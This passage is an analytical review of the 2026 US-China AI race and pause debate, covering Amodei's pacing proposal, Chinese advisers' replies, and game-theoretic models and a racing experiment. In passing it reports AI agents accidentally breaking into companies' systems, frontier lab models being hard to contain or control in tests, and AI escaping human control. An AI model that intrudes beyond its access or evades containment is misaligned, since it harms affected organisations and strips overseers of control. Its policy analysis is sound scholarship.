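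When Trump hosted Xi in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this. American AI agents had accidentally broken into companies' systems that summer, and if an agent did the same to systems in the other country, that country's government might take it for an attack. A hotline would help prevent that misunderstanding, but it would not limit what either country can build.

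By 2 October, the United States was willing to hear about Chinese accidents but not to work with China to prevent them. Despite the progress at the summit, Trump had turned down calls for the two countries to work together on safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The American government tightened its controls again on 16 November, when a Commerce Department rule extended them from chips to remote computing, which Chinese companies could use to train models on foreign machines. The Hong Kong news site 香港新聞網 responded with a commentary, *從芯片斷供到算力限流，中國AI換軌提速* ("From chip cut-offs to restricted computing, China's AI changes track faster"), that mocked Western claims that the rule would significantly slow Chinese AI.

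### The reply from China

China's Global Times had questioned Amodei's commercial motives in September. On 2 December, several senior Chinese advisers rejected the substance of his proposal at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a government-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "because of one concern or another". He wanted rules that would make AI systems trustworthy without restricting progress (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

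Gao and the White House both prefer making each system safer to limiting the speed of development, but for different reasons. Bessent argued that America had to go on because China would, while Gao, in his reported remarks, argued from the value of development itself. If that is the real reason, China would continue even if it were sure that America had stopped.

Bessent could fairly claim that Gao had proved him right. However, Gao spoke after Trump had declined to cooperate on safety and the United States had extended its controls, so Gao's remarks don't show how China would have answered a serious offer. Gao is also an adviser, and may have been speaking partly as the head of a laboratory that benefits from more AI research.

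Other prominent Chinese scientists have supported restraint. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western researchers, including Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. "Pacing the Frontier" raised a similar concern two years later, which suggests that the two sides could find experts to negotiate the technical details. But neither these scientists nor the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" decide Chinese or American policy.

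### Models that stay inside the labs

On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These models were reportedly far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

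The report doesn't give the number of employees who held each view, and its sources may have been among the most worried. But its account is consistent with what people had said openly in July and September.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect customers and make it harder for criminals to misuse the models. A lab could still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so this would not be a halt. The July signatories wanted to be able to pace this kind of automated development. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

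Keeping models internal could also make the race between states worse. Rival governments can test a public model, but they have to guess how capable a secret one is, and they might overestimate it. Houghton's warning in July about private systems now looks well founded. Embedded evaluators would help, since they could examine models a lab had not released, but a foreign government would have to trust their reports.

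### Is the race an excuse?

In 2025 Abiri complained that companies use the race with China to escape regulation. In 2026 executives who asked for a slowdown were accused of still using the race to protect their own position.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and argued that the industry should not be left to police itself. The leader has the most to gain from an agreement that preserves the current ranking. However, Altman and Elon Musk, who were not in the lead, also responded favourably to Amodei's essay, which is some evidence that the plan was not simply a way to hold competitors back. Altman had said in July that AI might need pacing "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new capabilities (Axios).

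Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities count, how large the lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself, because if AI may soon escape human control, there is little reason to assume that the United States would control the AI it won the race with.

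Amodei can answer the charge of contradiction. He thinks the danger depends on how developers build AI, and that careful ones can make it very small, so it matters who builds advanced AI first. But this answer works only for people who trust the developer, and Karpf was asking about that trust. Bauschard's questions about the size of the lead are harder to answer, and the answers affect how much of that lead the United States could safely give up to gain time.

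Amodei gives his fullest defence in the November essay, where he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He says Anthropic can improve the whole industry by competing on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice.

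Other companies might plausibly copy practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research. It is much less plausible that they would copy a slowdown, because they would lose customers. Amodei admits that the strategy of setting an example works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. One example is the month-long delay to protect its models from theft, though the models are also the company's main asset.

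His promise to stop is hard to test because he does not say what evidence would change his mind. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, Anthropic had already weakened or dropped an earlier promise to pause at set danger levels. A company can sincerely intend to stop when AI becomes too dangerous and still keep changing what it counts as too dangerous.

In the November essay, Amodei also proposes that frontier AI legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. It would be easier to hold Anthropic to this proposal. A binding speed limit would remove the excuse that a domestic competitor will go faster. A company that only wanted the excuse would have no reason to ask for such a law, unless it expected the rules to hurt its competitors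 more. Anthropic's response when Congress writes a limit that applies to its next model will be better evidence of its intentions than either essay.

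## Models and an experiment on racing and stopping, 2025–2026

In 2026, people who argued about a slowdown were largely guessing how a competitor would respond to restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people responded in a simple race played for money. Other recent work is theoretical and concerns whether stopping could be in a state's or a company's own interest.

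### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44% were South African and 11% Polish. Each player ran an imaginary company and competed against one anonymous opponent. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average.

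The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned points in each round.

| | Competitor chooses Safe | Competitor chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You choose Safe | You 1, competitor 1 | You 0.6, competitor 2.4 |
| You choose Unsafe | You 2.4, competitor 0.6 | You 2, competitor 2 |

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 45% chance of a setback. Losers kept their points. Everyone who finished received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

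From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it was not. They had also expected players who liked gambling to choose Unsafe at a different rate from other players, but found no clear difference.

The rules may explain why the size of the risk mattered so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the competitor always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and gets 59 points, while a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and earns 110.4. Even under the harshest rule, the chance of losing those points is 10%, which leaves an average of about 99, so players in every group had good reason to take some risk.

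Players tended to copy their competitor. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the calculation, if the competitor had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65% to 70%. But in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result could be due to chance.

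The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one calculation. In another, the effect was slightly smaller and could easily be due to chance. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were more likely than those behind to choose it again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take risks in response to other people's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless.

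### From players to governments

These players do not represent governments well. They had a few pounds at stake, could not talk to each other, had no option to halt and endangered nobody else. A government can negotiate, takes advice for months and must consider the people its mistakes would harm. Sheffer and colleagues found that politicians were more willing than citizens to continue a programme that had lost money, so the choices of ordinary people may not show what officials would do. But undergraduates, professors and trainee officers behaved much alike in the dollar auction.

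The habit of answering a competitor's last move might carry over, since it works for restraint as well as for risk. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players with four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, players did best by starting with Safe and then copying their competitor. In the 2019 model by Han and colleagues, copying did not help, because a safe developer had already lost the race by the time it responded. Losing the race matters less in the new game, because a reckless winner usually loses everything.

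However, after each round the players saw exactly what their competitor had chosen. Governments have only estimates of each other's AI work, so they may respond to a risky move that their rival never made.

### When a moratorium serves both states

Roussel and colleagues use a model to ask when two self-interested states would stop developing superintelligence. They are responding to critics of the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely. The critics said such a ban would go against each state's interest. Two members of the team work at the institute.

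Each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of escaping control. An AI built by a state that pauses carries no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both get −C.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and C is 3. If one races while the other pauses, the racer has an 82% chance of winning. A's payoff is listed first.

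| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

This is an assurance game, in which A should pause if it is more than 48% confident that B will pause. If C were 2 instead of 3, A would need 79% confidence.

The next table shows how large C must be for two equally capable states to stop.

| | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone pays if C is above |
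|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, if C is below 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust does not help. If C is above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival is certain to race. Pausing then lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%, because the state still has an 18% chance of winning and building the AI safely. If the disaster is bad enough, that reduction of three percentage points justifies accepting a much smaller chance of winning.

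A large lead changes the result. If C is 3 and A is so far ahead that it would remain the favourite even if it alone paused, A should pause whatever B does. But B should race, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It gives some support both to people who want the United States to use its lead to be careful and to those who expect China to keep racing if it does.

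A "pause" in this model differs from a permanent halt because a state that pauses can still win the race. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. Each state's payoff from a mutual pause is 0.50 because each has an even chance of being the one to build it. The model gives no payoff for the case where neither state ever builds it. It therefore supports building superintelligence more carefully, and it assumes that a pause removes all the danger.

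The 15% is an assumption loosely based on surveys of researchers, and nobody has measured C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to found in November 2023. In 2026, though, American officials heard much stronger warnings from the labs and still declined to slow down. They may put C below the threshold, or they may not trust China.

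### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing without estimating the danger. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. They argue that anyone who holds these beliefs should fear the race.

If China expected an American project to leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to sabotage or attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. Assuming that China does not understand the stakes contradicts the argument for racing, and a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. If China thinks it could win, the race is close and the United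 States might lose.

An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal threat to its maker if it escaped control. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep up. Such sudden growth would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the AI stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of their own country and might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

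Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but are less sure that a race would lead to an attack. They doubt that a state would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also fear war by miscalculation, because AI is hard to measure, and a state that is falling behind might let computers decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They want the United States to improve safety both on its own and through cooperation.

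This argument works only against people who hold both beliefs. Someone who expects AI to bring a useful but not decisive advantage can want to stay ahead without fearing a desperate attack. That person would see the race as less dangerous and would also think losing it matters less.

The hardest objection to Katzke and Futerman's argument appears in their own paper. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. The United States should then build, because that is the lower risk, even though it knows it is risking everyone's survival.

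This conclusion depends on how bad defeat is. If China's system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would bring a 2% chance of that disaster and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. A government would then do better to hold back if it considered dominance less than 44% as bad as losing control. A government that considers the two equally bad has a C of 0 in the moratorium model and races whatever its rival does.

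Katzke and Futerman recall that when scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of mankind. Few defence ministries would agree, but a state does not have to put humanity first to prefer a mutual halt. If an agreement with inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence from 20% to less than 10%, the United States should hold back even if it considered defeat and loss of control equally bad.

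So the objection is a good reason not to stop alone when the rival may well continue, but not a reason to refuse a mutual halt that each side can check. Both papers leave readers to estimate the important probabilities.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan models companies instead of states. Three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

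The danger grows as AI becomes more capable and falls as safety knowledge builds up. A slower lab reaches each dangerous stage knowing more about safety, although it also spends longer at that stage. With Gan's inputs, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra time raises it, so delay reduces the risk overall.

Gan measures risk as a hazard that adds up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so 75% corresponds to a total of 1.39. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the total by at least

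Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. The prize for commercial leadership is a share π of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning it. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3%.

A one-month head start is worth 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, of which 0.25% comes from earlier profits and 2.5% from better odds of winning. But the lab bears only a third of the hazard it adds, so a month of delay has to remove three times as much hazard to be worthwhile as it would if the lab bore all of it. The effects of the prize and the shared hazard therefore multiply. Under a common rule, no lab gains a head start and the labs count the whole hazard, so they keep slowing down until another month would save only 0.25%.

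| | Share of computing for capability research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Labs race, but bear all the hazard they add | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| No prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% in this table come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs in the model would race at that speed. The model's finding is how far the labs would slow down if their incentives changed.

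One lab cannot lower the risk much by slowing down alone. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would bring. Most of this drop comes from nearly removing one of three equal sources of danger, which would by itself lower the risk to about 61%. The other two labs also cut their capability research, but only from 50% to 35% of their computing. A voluntary promise by all three to slow down would not last, since each could gain by breaking it.

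### The White House accord in the model

Gan predicts, by the same reasoning, that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race. The companies agreed to controls and audits, but each can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before from going faster.

The accord could still make the race safer. If audits led every lab to devote 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would give up some of the extra safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

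The prediction follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord. The model does not allow for an auditor's report leading a board to stop a training run for two months, which would slow that run.

### How much depends on the 75%

Forecasters judged the chance of catastrophe to be 75%, and Gan treats that figure as the top of a range. If the chance is 25%, racing labs accept another month's delay when it reduces the total hazard by at least 1.7%, instead of 8.3%, and a common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

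Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Below about 12%, the labs would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize, so no value of κ can reproduce that speed. People who accept the researchers' figures therefore cannot use this model to blame the race on the prize, though they can still say that each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

Gan leaves out foreign competitors. The American government could impose a common rule on three American labs but not on Chinese ones, and American labs that took 69 months might no longer decide how AI was built.

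### What secrecy and new chips do to a pause

Fudenberg and Koh also study companies, but let them change speed at any time. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

Suppose developing AI at full speed raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research moves at half that speed. The outcome then depends on the yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety.

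| Risk of disaster | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects |
| Above 10% a year | Both keep pace with safety if they start level with it |

A risk of 5% a year equals the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. A risk of 10% equals what a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. When the risk is between 5% and 10%, the firms are in an assurance game. They can sustain a slow pace by threatening to race forever if either firm breaks away.

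That threat works only if a firm notices the break. In a second version, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm sees its rival's models only when the rival releases them, after a fixed delay, so a firm that cheats can build a lead in the meantime. In the example above, if firms discount future profits at 15% a year and the risk is 5.5%, they can sustain a slow pace only if the delay is no longer than about a year. If the risk is 7%, the delay can be nearly five years. If the risk is below 5%, they race even if each sees the other's models immediately.

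This bears on the labs' debate about keeping their strongest models internal. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, teams often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Those teams had to race, so they could use the information only to judge how close the contest was. In the new model, firms can slow down and use the information to check that the other is doing so too. Governments may therefore have good reason to hide their progress in an unrestrained race and to reveal it once they want an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in passing that their results might apply to the United States and China.

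Even a well-monitored pause may become harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan's companion paper on countries, adds that the stock of chips keeps growing during a pause. If the stock doubles every six months and research speeds up in proportion, a secret project that would take a year with the chips available at the start of the pause would take three months with those available a year later. The other side would then have less time to discover the project and respond. In one of the paper's examples, the countries can sustain cooperation for just under 19 months. They could presumably do so for longer if they also limited new chips.

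### Comparing the results

| Work | What helps to make stopping stable | What breaks it | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A competitor who has just been careful | A competitor's risky move, and perhaps falling behind | Any option to halt, and harm to others |
| Roussel and colleagues | A disaster much worse than defeat, and trust | Fear of defeat, or a follower far behind | Politics within states, and the value of never building superintelligence |
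| Katzke and Futerman; Rendall and colleagues | Fear of war and loss of control, and inspections | A belief that the rival will build it anyway | Estimates of the main probabilities |
| Gan, on labs | A rule that binds every lab | The prize for being early | Foreign rivals and income from customers |
| Fudenberg and Koh | High risk and quick disclosure | Low risk or long secrecy | Harm beyond the firms, and the cost of development |

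The models by Roussel and colleagues and by Fudenberg and Koh both imply that states or firms will find it easier to stop as the danger grows. But the players in the experiment barely responded to a ninefold increase in the maximum risk. Each player's risk affected only that player, and the stakes were tiny, but the result is still a reason to doubt that greater danger alone will produce restraint.

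Like the earlier models, this work leaves out past spending. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing. The experiment comes closest with its finding that players who chose Unsafe in the first round were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but these players may simply have been bolder.

The omission matters most for Gan's common rule. Under that rule, labs would use almost none of their computing capacity for capability research for nearly six years, yet that capacity would keep doubling every six months and end up almost 3,000 times as large. Someone would have to pay for those chips while the models that customers use barely improved. A lab with loans to repay might oppose the rule even if all its rivals had to obey it.
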